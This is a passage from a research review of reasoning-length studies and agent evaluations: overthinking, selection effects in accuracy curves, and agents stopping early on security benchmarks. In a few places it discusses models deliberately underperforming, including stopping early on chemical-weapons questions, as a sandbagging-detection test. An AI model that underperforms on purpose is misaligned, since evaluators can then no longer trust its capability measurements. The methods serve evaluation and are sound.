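Another approach is to look for correct answers inside traces that end in wrong ones. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) let a model finish its trace, then cut the trace after every step (roughly every line) and forced an answer from each partial version. When the model was right at some cut, they call the reasoning after it harmful overthinking if the final answer was wrong, and verbose overthinking if the final answer was still right, because the extra reasoning wasted tokens without reducing accuracy.

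They then calculated how accurate the models would be if someone who knew the answers stopped each trace at its first correct cut. On GPQA, a Qwen3 model would score 77.9% instead of 55.8%, and on AIME 2025 it would score 91.7% instead of 58.3%. Five models that reason about images also showed gains on every benchmark, though usually smaller ones. An automated judge compared the last correct cut with the final answer in these five models' harmful traces. It attributed the errors mostly to misread images and faulty logic, and calculation errors were never the leading cause for any model on any benchmark.

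These gains exaggerate how much a model loses by reasoning on, because the calculation counts a correct answer at any point in the trace as a success. A model guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in ten independent tries 94% of the time. Neighbouring cuts share most of their text, so their answers aren't independent, but Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged about 125 steps, which leaves many chances to be right by luck. Choosing the best cut separately for each trace inflates the gains in the same way.

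Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24% of solved cases) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the opposite of what lucky guessing would produce. Blind luck also can't explain the gain on AIME, which isn't multiple-choice. But a model that tries several candidate answers in its trace may reach the right one without having a good reason to settle on it.

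Stopping a trace when its answer stops changing can lower accuracy, which suggests that a stable answer is not a reliable sign that the reasoning is finished. Caldarella and colleagues stopped traces once the answer had stayed the same for five steps. This nearly halved average length, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the share of traces that lost a correct answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. With a wait of only two steps, accuracy was lower still, at 63.2%. The rule probably cut off traces that had switched from a correct answer to a wrong one and would later have switched back.

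### When finished traces leave the average

When models choose how long their traces run, accuracy can fall as the budget grows simply because some traces finish and drop out of the average. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) examine curves that average, at each budget, over only the traces still running. Models tend to finish easy problems early and get them right, so the traces left at large budgets are mostly attempts at hard problems and have lower average accuracy.

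The paper's example has four traces. At the first budget, three would give the right answer if forced to stop and one would give a wrong answer, so accuracy is 75%. Two of the three correct traces then finish, leaving one right and one wrong, so accuracy among the traces still running is 50%. Accuracy falls by 25 percentage points because the finished traces are no longer counted, even though no answer has changed.

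A short identity separates this effect from real changes in the answers. Let $S$ be the set of traces still running at budget $T$, and $S'$ the smaller set still running at a later budget $T'$. Write $a_T(S)$ for the share of traces in $S$ whose forced answer at $T$ is right. The curve changes by $a_{T'}(S') - a_T(S)$. Now subtract and add $a_T(S')$, which is how the surviving traces were doing at the earlier budget:

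$$a_{T'}(S') - a_T(S) = \underbrace{a_{T'}(S') - a_T(S')}_{\text{change within the same traces}} + \underbrace{a_T(S') - a_T(S)}_{\text{change in which traces remain}}$$

The first part compares accuracy on the same traces at two budgets, and equals the share that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. The second part is the selection effect. It compares two groups of traces at one budget, so it can't reflect answers changing between budgets. In the example, the first part is 50 − 50 = 0 and the second is 50 − 75 = −25.

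Zhou and colleagues applied this to a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters on 367 of the harder MATH-500 problems. The model generated one trace of up to 4,096 tokens per problem. Every 512 tokens, Zhou's team forced an answer from a copy of the trace and let the original continue. Accuracy among unfinished traces peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined. The changes below are in percentage points.

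| Budget (tokens) | Traces still running | Accuracy among them | Change within the same traces | Change in which traces remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 270 | 56.7% | | |
| 2,560 | 222 | 51.8% | +3.6 | −8.5 |
| 3,072 | 192 | 50.0% | +2.1 | −3.9 |
| 3,584 | 172 | 50.6% | +3.5 | −2.9 |
| 4,096 | 151 | 48.3% | −0.7 | −1.6 |

Over the whole range, the accuracy of the surviving traces rose by 8.5 points (95% interval 2.1 to 14.5), but selection lowered accuracy by 16.8 points, so observed accuracy fell by 8.3 points. For a model with seven billion parameters, the gain was 20.0 points and the loss from selection was 24.4.

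The researchers repeated the analysis with four more models, a second benchmark, different numerical precisions and a longer cap. In every case, the change within traces was positive and selection was negative. The evidence is weakest at large budgets. Between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, accuracy among the 1.5B model's unfinished traces fell by 28.6 points. Selection accounted for −36.5 points and change within traces for +7.9, but the interval for the change within traces ran from −4.4 to 21.8, so a modest real loss at those lengths remains possible.

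### The value of stopping

Accuracy within traces could rise on average even if the model lost many right answers, as long as it corrected more wrong ones. Deciding whether a particular trace should stop requires comparing two probabilities at the same point. The first, which Zhou and colleagues call the commitment, is the probability $c$ that the answer is right if the model stops now. The second, which they call the verdict, is the probability $v$ that the final answer is right if the model continues. Stopping instead of continuing changes the probability of a right answer by $c - v$.

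Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correctly if they continue. If stopping now would give the first a 75% chance of being correct and the second a 25% chance, it would raise expected accuracy by 25 percentage points on the first and lower it by 25 on the second. A forecast of the final result would be 50% for both traces, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

The gap between the two probabilities equals the damage still to come. At the end of the trace, at step $\tau$, the current answer is the final answer, so the expected value of $c_\tau$ as seen from step $t$ is $v_t$. All the intermediate changes in $c$ add up to $c_\tau - c_t$, which gives

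$$c_t - v_t = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s=t}^{\tau-1}(c_{s+1}-c_s)\right]$$

where the expectation takes into account everything the model has written up to $t$. If reasoning will on balance spoil the answer, the sum is negative and stopping is worth something. The forecast $v$ gives no such warning. An accurate forecast already allows for any damage it can foresee, so it doesn't drift down as the damage occurs. Many tools for monitoring reasoning estimate only this forecast.

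To measure the gap, Zhou and colleagues took every 1.5B trace that had a correct answer at some checkpoint within the first 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the trace ended. They ran four fresh continuations from each of the resulting 379 starting points. Because every starting answer was correct, any wrong ending was a loss from continuing. The average loss was 3.6 points (interval 2.2 to 5.2).

The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer, and at only 13 did two or more lose it. In a larger set of 2,936 traces, 3.4% had a correct answer early on and ended with a wrong one. Ten of the 367 problems produced 40% of those cases, so some problems evidently lead this model away from the right answer repeatedly.

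Even the best possible stopping rule would therefore improve accuracy only slightly. Using the correct answers, the researchers stopped each trace in a held-out set at its first correct checkpoint and let traces with no correct checkpoint run to the end. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 points for the 7B. These gains are imprecise because they come from two traces out of 110 and two out of 80, and their intervals run from 0 to 4.5 points and from 0 to 6.2 points. Perfect stopping would also have saved 39% of the tokens. None of the practical stopping rules the researchers replayed improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

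Two points is far less than the 22 to 33 points that Caldarella and colleagues found for Qwen3. Part of the difference is that Caldarella's group forced an answer after every step, while Zhou and colleagues forced one every 512 tokens, and frequent checks catch more correct answers that appear only briefly. On a set of 240 traces, Zhou's group found five that lost a correct answer when they checked every 512 tokens and seven when they checked every 256. When they required the correct answer to appear at two checkpoints in a row, the count for the 7B model fell from nine to three.

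The tasks also differ, since GPQA and AIME are harder than MATH-500 and Qwen3's traces were very long. Zhou and colleagues' one attempt at AIME can't settle the matter, because only 12 of its 120 traces reached a correct answer early enough to lose it, and none of those 12 lost it.

### Which declines selection can explain

Zhou and colleagues go too far in concluding that the declining curves in the literature come largely from which traces remain in the average. This selection effect can occur only if traces drop out of the average as they finish, and in most of the studies above they don't. *When More Thinking Hurts*, which Zhou and colleagues cite for the decline, forces every trace to every budget.

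| Study | What sets the length | What the average covers | Can selection explain a fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does Thinking More always Help?* | Repeated "Wait" | All problems | No |
| *When More Thinking Hurts*, main runs | Caps and "Wait" | All problems | No |
| *When More Thinking Hurts*, free runs | The model | Different problems at each length | Yes |
| *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, controlled | A request in the prompt or an effort setting | All questions | No |
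| *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, natural | The model | All questions, but different attempts | Yes, among attempts |
| Caldarella and colleagues, accuracy by cut | Cuts in finished traces | All traces | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | The model, up to a cap | Unfinished traces only | Yes |

The reply applies best to the free runs in *When More Thinking Hurts*. To rule out forcing as the cause of the decline, the researchers let the DeepSeek model choose its own length. It got 71.9% right with traces under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% with traces over 12,000. They took this as confirmation of overthinking, but also noted that the longer traces tended to come from harder problems. When Zhou and colleagues sorted their own traces from a 1.5B model by length, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens. When they excluded the traces that hit the cap, it fell by only 2.4 points.

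One of Caldarella and colleagues' results may have the same flaw. They report that 100 steps after a model first reaches a correct answer, the probability that it is still correct has dropped to about 20%. If the average leaves out traces that end before then, such as one that finishes after 20 steps, the later steps reflect only long traces in which the model had trouble.

Neither selection nor anything else in Zhou and colleagues' results can explain the 17-point drop on GSM8K, because they never push a model past its own stopping point. In their experiments, "continuing" means letting the model reason until it stops by itself or reaches the cap. In the GSM8K runs, the researchers prevented the model from stopping, often many times. Both findings can be true, because a model may rarely lose accuracy by reasoning until it stops by itself but lose a lot when forced to continue for another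 10,000 tokens.

The effort gap depends on what happens after the model tries to stop, so the forced studies are more relevant. The accuracy declines in those studies have at least two possible causes. The model may abandon good answers as it keeps reasoning, which *When More Thinking Hurts* reports in most of the traces it examined. Or the buildup of inserted text may reduce accuracy, as Metel and colleagues' results with a trimmed working memory suggest.

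If accuracy falls when "Wait" is repeatedly appended, that is good evidence that the model was right not to continue *in that way*, but weaker evidence that no further reasoning could have helped. The counting tasks with distractors are stronger evidence for stopping early, because the model did best on them with no reasoning, and the researchers lengthened its traces without preventing it from stopping.

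### What a forced answer midway measures

Much of this evidence relies on forcing an answer partway through a trace and treating it as the answer the model had reached by then. Zhou and colleagues tested that assumption at 90 points where the 1.5B model had a correct answer. At each point, they inserted a sentence in which the model appears to report finding an error and gives a wrong answer as the correct one. For 60 points, they used the model's most common wrong answer to that problem in other runs. For the other 30, they used the right answer plus one.

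When the researchers forced an answer immediately after the hint, the model answered correctly in only 32.2% of cases and repeated the planted answer in 64.4%. When they let it continue reasoning, it ended with the correct answer in 93.6% of cases, almost the same as the 94.4% it achieved from those points with no hint, and with the planted answer in only 5.0%.

A vaguer interruption had little effect on either measure. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying that the answer was incorrect and the solution needed redoing, without giving an alternative, forced answers were right in 91.7% of cases and continued ones in 95.8%. The drop in accuracy in the first experiment therefore came mainly from the specific wrong number at the end of the text, which the model copied when it had to answer at once.

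A forced answer can thus reflect the last thing in the trace more than the reasoning before it. Since one sentence can turn the forced answer from a sound trace wrong, a passing mention of the right number can presumably produce a right answer from an unsound trace. Some of the traces that Caldarella and colleagues count as having reached the answer may only have mentioned it. In Zhou and colleagues' data, many losses are temporary. Of the 367 traces from the 1.5B model, 40 went from a right forced answer to a wrong one at some point, but only 13 that had been right at a checkpoint ended wrong.

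The experiment used one small model on mathematics, and the trace before each hint already led to the right answer, which made recovery easier. Still, a dip in accuracy at one cut doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the answer. An evaluator can check whether it recovers by running several fresh continuations from that point. The same method works where the model tries to stop. The evaluator can accept the answer in one copy of the trace, block the stop in several others, and compare the results.

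## Agents that stop with budget left

Comparing runs that stop with runs that continue also works for agents. An agent's effort includes its reasoning tokens, its turns (each a single response from the model), and its calls to tools such as a command line or web browser.

An agent may stop calling tools and report that it has finished, or the evaluator's program may cut it off at a cap on turns, tokens, time or money. Suppose two runs each have a cap of ten million tokens. The first agent is still debugging when it reaches the cap, while the second stops after 600,000 tokens and reports that the task is done. Raising the cap to fifty million would let the first agent keep working but wouldn't affect the second. To learn whether the second agent stopped too soon, the evaluator has to make it continue.

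Only forcing an agent to continue after it stops on its own tests how much work it chose to do. If a cap ended the run, the evaluator limited the effort, and nobody knows where the agent would have stopped. Forcing continuation and raising the cap can both improve scores, and some studies combine them, so readers can easily mistake the benefit of a higher cap for evidence that agents give up early.

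### Raising the cap

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published two accounts of large token budgets in 2026. The earlier one, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, describes agents that had up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a set of private cybersecurity tasks. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. That figure is a share of tasks, not a rise in average accuracy, and would be about six tasks if the set had the 71 that McFadyen and colleagues report for AISI's collection. Over the whole range, the results were roughly log-linear, with each doubling of the budget adding about the same number of percentage points, though AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely.

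A fixed cap affects the longest tasks most. AISI's later account, *More compute, more capability*, reports that the minimum number of tokens any agent needed for a task rose with the time a skilled person would take to do it. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% time horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. This horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes four times out of five. These results show that low caps hide capability, but they are not evidence that the agents chose to stop early.

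AISI also reports that raising the budget from one to ten million tokens improved performance by "~25%" on two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. It does not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative gain, but the figures in the paper by McFadyen and colleagues suggest a relative gain. In the same sentence, AISI reports a gain of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions. In the paper, the average gain on FrontierMath between one and ten million tokens was 11.7 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, it was 11.9 points over a much wider range, from 64,000 to five million tokens. Those two gains cannot average 22 points. But success on FrontierMath rose from about 51% to about 63%, a relative gain of 23%. If the software figure is also relative, it corresponds to roughly 13 points.

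Most of that improvement occurs within the range of budgets that published evaluations use. Raising the budget from the top of that range to the paper's own cap added only 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro.

Besides changing the token cap, McFadyen and colleagues used a form of forced continuation. Their agents could submit an answer up to 999 times in one run, and the run counted as a success if any submission was correct. After each submission that didn't end the run, a message invited the agent to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. The agent was told whether its answer was right in half of the runs, and only that it had been saved in the other half. A run could end at the token cap, or earlier if a second model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

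The table shows how much success rose after the first submission, in percentage points, and what ended the runs without feedback.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Ended by repeated answers | Ended by the token cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.5% | 34.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 98.1% | 1.9% |
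| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 12.7 | 15.7 | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The gains without feedback come closest to measuring an effort gap, because the agent had already submitted an answer and was only asked to reconsider. They suggest that agents often submit before they have done their best. But these gains are upper limits, since a run kept its credit for a correct answer even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers credited only the first or last submission, success fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

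Feedback from the evaluator lets an agent rule out wrong answers, which helps a lot on Humanity's Last Exam. AISI's 25% figure for software comes from runs with this kind of feedback, so longer work, repeated submissions and feedback may all have contributed to it. Neither publication reports how much each contributed.

On four of the five benchmarks, the token cap ended fewer than one in ten of the runs without feedback. In nearly all the other runs, the agent kept submitting the same answer, so a higher cap would have made no difference. On Terminal-Bench, a third of the runs without feedback reached the cap, and all six models were still improving at that point.

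### Making agents continue

Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, made agents continue after they had stopped on their own. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 security tasks, each scored from 0 to 16 by the number of capabilities a program verified. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, could take up to 2,000 turns per run. In ordinary runs, the first response without a tool call ended the run. In continued runs, the agent instead received a fixed reminder that budget remained, with a request to keep working.

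No ordinary run reached the 2,000-turn cap. DeepSeek ended 119 of its 123 runs itself (96.7%), and MiMo ended 114 of its 123 (92.7%). The other runs hit a limit on output or conversation length, or crashed. Raising the turn cap would therefore have changed nothing, but continuation raised DeepSeek's mean score from 3.07 to 4.90 and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39.

These averages compare separate runs, so the continued runs could have been ahead by luck before their first stop. Kang and colleagues also report how much each continued run gained between its first stop and its end. The average gain was 1.56 points over the 116 DeepSeek runs that continued after a stop and 1.90 points over the 41 such MiMo runs. Averaged over all 123 DeepSeek runs, this gain is about 1.5 points, so it accounts for most of the 1.83-point difference between the averages. But only 53 of the 116 DeepSeek runs and 22 of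 the 41 MiMo runs gained anything after their first stop.

Three fresh attempts together achieved less than one continued run. On the 21 tasks that a stronger model had fully solved, three ordinary DeepSeek runs together covered 25.3% of the possible capabilities, while a single continued run averaged 37%. For MiMo, the figures were 32.4% and 40%. But a continued DeepSeek run cost $3.36 on average and an ordinary one $0.21, so a comparison at equal cost would need sixteen ordinary runs.

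The gains shrank as the runs went on. DeepSeek's average gain fell from 1.57 points between turns 101 and 200 to 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, 41.9% of its turns were further attempts to stop. These turns use budget without doing any work, so the turn count overstates effort late in a run. Evaluators should therefore count tool calls separately.

A cluster of attempts to stop was a much better sign that the agent had nothing more to gain than a single attempt was. The researchers looked for points where at least four of the last 20 responses were attempts to stop, then followed the agent until its next summary or the end of the run. DeepSeek made no further gain in 96.1% of these stretches and MiMo in 99.6%.

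### Premature judgements and better context management

A run of 2,000 turns can produce more text than a model can handle at once. When the conversation in a continued run reached 850,000 tokens, the program had the model write a summary and start again from it, with all its files still in place. In some of these summaries, the model wrote that a capability it had not yet achieved was impossible. This happened at least once in 82.9% of DeepSeek's runs and 49.4% of MiMo's.

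Agents stopped sooner after a summary that contained a judgement of impossibility. When DeepSeek stopped again, it did so after an average of 66.2 turns if the summary contained one and 115.6 if it did not. For MiMo, the averages were 80.6 and 108.8. Some of the judgements were premature, since in 43 cases DeepSeek later achieved a capability it had called impossible, and MiMo did so in 18.

Most of the judgements may still have been sensible responses to hard tasks. DeepSeek later achieved 10.6% of the capabilities it had judged impossible, compared with 21.8% in runs on the same tasks without such a judgement. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the lower figure counts only what the agent achieved after the judgement, while the higher one counts achievements at any point in the run.

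To see whether a better way of handling the conversation would help, Kang and colleagues developed SCoRe. It keeps the summaries but also makes the agent summarize and restart whenever stops cluster, and it has the model list any judgement of impossibility as an unproven conclusion. They compared it with several other methods on the 21 tasks. These are the mean scores out of 16:

| What happens when the agent stops | DeepSeek | MiMo |
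|---|---|---|
| The run ends | 3.51 | 4.10 |
| It continues and manages its own history | 4.17 | not tested |
| It continues, with periodic resets and no summary | 5.17 | not tested |
| It continues and delegates subtasks to separate branches | 5.89 | not tested |
| It continues, with a summary when the conversation is nearly full | 5.95 | 6.38 |
| It continues with SCoRe | 6.65 | 7.62 |

Every continued DeepSeek run had the same ceiling of 2,000 turns, but the gain over stopping ranged from 0.66 to 3.14 points, depending on how the program handled the conversation. No single row therefore measures how much effort DeepSeek left unused. Even the 2.44-point gain with plain summaries is partly due to the summaries, which ordinary runs didn't have. The summaries probably mattered little before the first stop, since only one of DeepSeek's 123 ordinary runs filled its context. They mattered more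 afterwards, when the agent needed a usable record of hundreds of turns.

Separate tests of SCoRe's two parts do not support the idea that judgements of impossibility alone cause the early stopping. DeepSeek scored 5.95 with plain summaries, 5.32 with the relabelling of judgements alone, and 6.14 with the extra restarts alone. Differences of this size could be noise on 21 tasks, but the restarts look more useful than the relabelling. SCoRe also lost its advantage when the program forced a summary at 250,000 tokens instead of 850,000, scoring 5.49 against 5.68 for plain summaries.

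To estimate danger, an evaluator should use the highest-scoring row, whatever combination of effort and help produced it. Over three runs, MiMo covered 67.0% of the capabilities on these tasks with SCoRe and 32.4% when the program let it stop. To estimate the effort gap, an evaluator should use the simplest continuation that keeps the agent working and report the gain from better context management separately.

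### When more turns bring no gain

Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, found that early stopping was not what limited their agent's success, although it looked like an obvious fault. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, to operate websites by practising single skills such as setting a filter. Practice improved those skills, but the agent then tended to end whole tasks early. Its median run on 154 tasks from WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of realistic websites, fell from 40 steps to 8, and its success rate fell from 27.1% to 20.3%.

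The researchers then trained the model on the same data without the final "done" step of each example. The new agent used its whole budget of 40 actions in 96% of runs. It succeeded on 22.5% of the WebArena-Lite tasks, compared with 20.3% for the agent that stopped early. On 62 tasks from websites not seen in training, the new agent succeeded on 34.4% and the one that stopped early on 39.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

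This experiment changed the agent's training rather than making a finished run continue, so it is weaker evidence about effort than the ExploitBench results. An agent that has never practised finishing may also be bad at submitting its work. On the 21 unseen tasks that required an answer, success fell from 34.9% to 23.8%. But the longer runs also did no better on the other 41 tasks, which required no answer. They succeeded 39.8% of the time, compared with 41.5% for the shorter runs.

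Adding a planner did help. The planner was an untrained copy of the model that split each task into single steps and passed them to the trained agent. Success rose to 58.1% on the unseen websites and 36.4% on WebArena-Lite. The agent that stopped early seems to have lacked a way to break a task down, which allowing it another 30 actions couldn't provide.

ExploitBench may suit continuation better because a program there shows the agent which capabilities it has verified. AISI likewise finds that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. More turns may be useless when the obstacle is outside the agent. For example, if its only source of information keeps returning errors, the agent can spend its whole budget repeating calls without learning anything.

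### A test for runs that the agent ended

Counting who ended each run is a cheap first step. In the ordinary ExploitBench runs of Kang and colleagues, the agents themselves ended 233 of 246, and a higher turn cap could not have helped in those 233. The count doesn't show how many of them would have gone further with more turns, and for that the evaluator needs an experiment:

1. Log what ended each run: the agent's own stop, a cap, a full context window, an error, or a rule such as the check for repeated answers. Record the tokens, turns and tool calls used so far.
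2. Whenever an agent stops by itself, decide at random whether the run ends there or continues. If each task has several runs, do this separately for each task, so that both groups contain the same tasks.
3. Send the continued runs a fixed message that gives no hint about whether the work is right. Repeat it after each further stop, until the run has used a set number of extra turns.
4. Score the final state of every run with the same program, and compare the two groups.

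The random choice of which runs to continue has to include runs in which the agent has already succeeded. If the evaluator continued only the failures, the agent could infer from the message that something was wrong, and the comparison would miss agents that spoil finished work when made to continue. To count that damage, the score should depend on the final state, not the best state along the way, unless the purpose is to estimate danger.

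Take an invented evaluation with 400 runs, of which the agent ended 300 by itself. The evaluator accepts 150 of these stops, and 60 of those runs are successful. The other 150 continue, and 78 succeed. Success rises from 40% to 52%. If $p_c$ and $p_a$ are the success rates of the continued and accepted runs, and $n_c$ and $n_a$ their numbers, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c} + \frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{n_a}}$$

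The standard error is 5.7 points, so the 95% interval for the 12-point difference runs from about 0.8 to 23.2. The formula treats the runs as independent, so if there are several runs per task, the evaluator should compare the groups within each task and then average the differences.

Since the agent ended three quarters of the runs, continuing those runs would raise success over the whole evaluation by about 9 percentage points. This increase is the effort gap at this one larger budget. Scoring copies of the continued runs after 50, 100 and 200 extra turns would give three points on a dose-response curve.

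This comparison should exclude the 100 runs that ended without the agent stopping by itself. Those that reached a cap should resume with a higher one, and can enter the random draw if the agent later stops by itself. Published results seldom include enough detail to sort runs this way. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 sources for the limits used in their evaluations, and found that 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no cap on turns.

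A third group of runs can measure the value of help. These runs also continue, but with a better method of handling the conversation, such as SCoRe. The difference between the accepted runs and the plainly continued ones estimates the gain from effort, and the difference between the plainly continued runs and the third group estimates the gain from help. If neither continued group improves, the agent may have reached its limit, but a model that underperforms on purpose could also waste the extra turns.

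## What else can produce a gap

If a forced budget raises accuracy by more than chance would explain, the model stopped too early to do its best. It may have held back deliberately, but it may also have been saving tokens or have misjudged where further reasoning would help, or the forcing itself may have helped it. An evaluator can test for each explanation, because they predict different results when the penalty for using tokens, the order of the tasks or the inserted text changes.

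### Stopping early to save tokens

More reasoning can raise accuracy and still not be worth its cost. Zhou and colleagues also allow for this cost when they compare stopping with continuing. With $c$ and $v$ again the probabilities of a right answer if the model stops now or continues, $\lambda$ the price of one token and $\mathbb{E}[K]$ the expected number of further tokens, the value of continuing is

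$$v - c - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[K]$$

The model should continue only while the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the penalty per token, $\lambda$, times the number of extra tokens it expects to use. *OS-Pruner* (2026), which presents a method for shortening reasoning traces, interprets $\lambda$ as the rise in confidence needed to justify one more token. A model can therefore be right to stop while still unsure of its answer, if another thousand tokens are unlikely to improve it.

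The table shows a hypothetical model whose accuracy rises with the amount of reasoning it does. The last two columns subtract a penalty for the tokens used, at two rates given in percentage points per thousand tokens.

| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | After a price of 2 points | After a price of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 48 | 49.5 |
| 2,000 | 62 | 58 | 61 |
| 4,000 | 70 | 62 | 68 |
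| 8,000 | 74 | 58 | 70 |
| 16,000 | 75 | 43 | 67 |

The model's capability is the same in all three cases, but its best stopping point depends on the token price. At the higher price, it does best to stop at 4,000 tokens, which leaves a gap of 5 points. At the lower price, it does best to stop at 8,000, which leaves a gap of 1 point. When tokens are free, it does best to continue to 16,000, which leaves no gap.

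If a right answer is worth a dollar, each percentage point of accuracy is worth a cent, so the higher price is two cents per thousand tokens. Real costs can be about this large. In Moon's test of two requests to Claude Sonnet 5, the more expensive one cost about one cent more per call. At a dollar per right answer, it would have to add just over one point of accuracy to pay for itself.

Most tests don't penalize a model for using tokens, so any pressure to use fewer has to come from an instruction or from training. Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give examples of both in *Hierarchical Budget Policy Optimization for Adaptive Reasoning*. They started the reasoning trace of DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model, with a sentence promising to answer in as few tokens as possible. Its average use across four benchmarks fell from 4,744 tokens to 2,001, and its accuracy fell from 63.7% to 51.7%. An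 evaluator who didn't know about the sentence would find a 12-point gap, although the model was only following that sentence.

The paper mainly describes a way to train models to reason more briefly. The model makes 16 attempts at each training question, split into four groups with budgets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 2,560 tokens. Each attempt begins with a statement that the model will answer within its group's budget. Only correct answers earn a reward, which is larger in groups with smaller budgets and is reduced if the attempt exceeds its budget. This training cut a distilled DeepSeek model's average output from 7,921 tokens to 3,120, while average accuracy rose from 56.3% to 59.4%. Most of that rise came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so the improvement is uncertain, but the training did no obvious harm.

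When Lyu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR with a cruder reward that simply favoured shorter correct answers, its token use on MATH-500 fell from 2,938 to 478, and its accuracy fell from 87.0% to 77.6%. They say the resulting model gives short responses whatever the problem requires. A developer who trained a model this way to save money could produce a large effort gap without intending to.

Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, attribute lost accuracy to length penalties that are the same for every token. A model can reduce such a penalty by dropping a necessary step as easily as by dropping filler. One version of DeepScaleR, which other researchers had trained to hit a target length, lost 13.8 points on AIME 2024. Massoli and colleagues instead penalise each token according to how improbable it is under a separate language model. With a mild penalty, DeepScaleR's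 traces became about 24% shorter and its average accuracy rose by 1.5 points. Knowing that a developer penalised length therefore doesn't establish that the penalty caused a gap. The evaluator has to know how the penalty worked, or compare the model with a version from before that stage of training.

A model might also save computation without such training. *Are More Tokens Rational?* tests this with puzzles in which the model has to work out from a series of trials which two of up to 16 variables determine an outcome. The models mostly checked every pair in turn when there were few variables, but as the number grew they increasingly used each trial to rule out many pairs at once, except on puzzles where that method works badly. The researchers conclude that models can learn to use computation rationally even if no reward depends on how much they use.

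That conclusion does little to support the idea that the effort gap comes from models saving tokens. A puzzle with more variables takes more text to solve whether or not the model considers how many tokens it uses, and the reasoning models were nearly always right, so they had given up no accuracy to save tokens. The researchers also acknowledge that trace length may reflect limits on how well a model keeps track of earlier steps rather than a deliberate choice about how much to write.

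To test whether a model stops early to save tokens, an evaluator can tell it that token use doesn't matter and only accuracy counts. If the gap shrinks, the model was probably saving tokens. An unchanged gap doesn't rule this out, because the model may have a habit from training that instructions can't override. The evaluator can check for such a habit by comparing stopping points across tasks. A model that applies the same threshold everywhere should stop where another thousand tokens would add about the same accuracy on every kind of task. Suppose it stops on ordinary chemistry when another thousand tokens would add 0.2 points, but on questions about chemical weapons when they would add 3. A single threshold can't explain both, so the evaluator needs another explanation for the early stop on the weapons questions.

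### Failing to ration

Some of a model's stops are well timed. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model answered mathematics questions with a limit of 512 tokens. It finished 37.4% of them within the limit and got 99.0% of those right, so more tokens could hardly have improved its accuracy on them. When the limit cut it off, it was right only 31.8% of the time. But the questions it finished were probably easy, and deciding when to stop on an easy question takes little judgement.

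Models do much worse when they have to choose which questions to reason about. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a single token budget for each exam. The model could see how many points each question was worth, and could skip questions or take them in any order. The researchers measured the tokens used on each question by splitting each trace at the question numbers.

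The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared and used fewer tokens on the later ones. The correlation between a question's position and the number of tokens used on it was −0.17 on exams with 5 questions and −0.48 on exams with 20. The correlation between point value and tokens used was between 0.00 and 0.11. On the longest exams, the five open-weight models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions.

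Fan and colleagues also checked whether these 40% were the best questions to work on. They had each model solve every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, then ranked the questions by points per token, scoring those it still got wrong as zero. On 10-question exams with random point values and the easiest questions first, the questions a model worked on overlapped 59% with the best ones, the same as expected by chance. The model spent 32% of its tokens on questions it had failed with the large budget.

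Sharing one budget across many questions can produce a gap without any concealment. On 20-question exams, all seven models scored lower with a shared budget, by an average of 5.0 points, than when the researchers asked each question separately with an equal share of the same total. Part of the difference may arise because putting 20 questions in one prompt can itself cause confusion. On 5-question exams, the models scored slightly higher on average with the shared budget, so the problem depends on how many questions share it.

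Instructing the models to plan their token use helped them reach more questions, but not favor those worth more points. On the longest exams, the share of questions on which the open-weight models did substantial work rose from 40% to 54%, while the correlation between tokens and point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The test may somewhat understate how well the models can allocate tokens, because they were given the total budget but no running count, and models are poor at counting their own tokens. The prompt also told them to think through each question carefully, which discourages skipping any.

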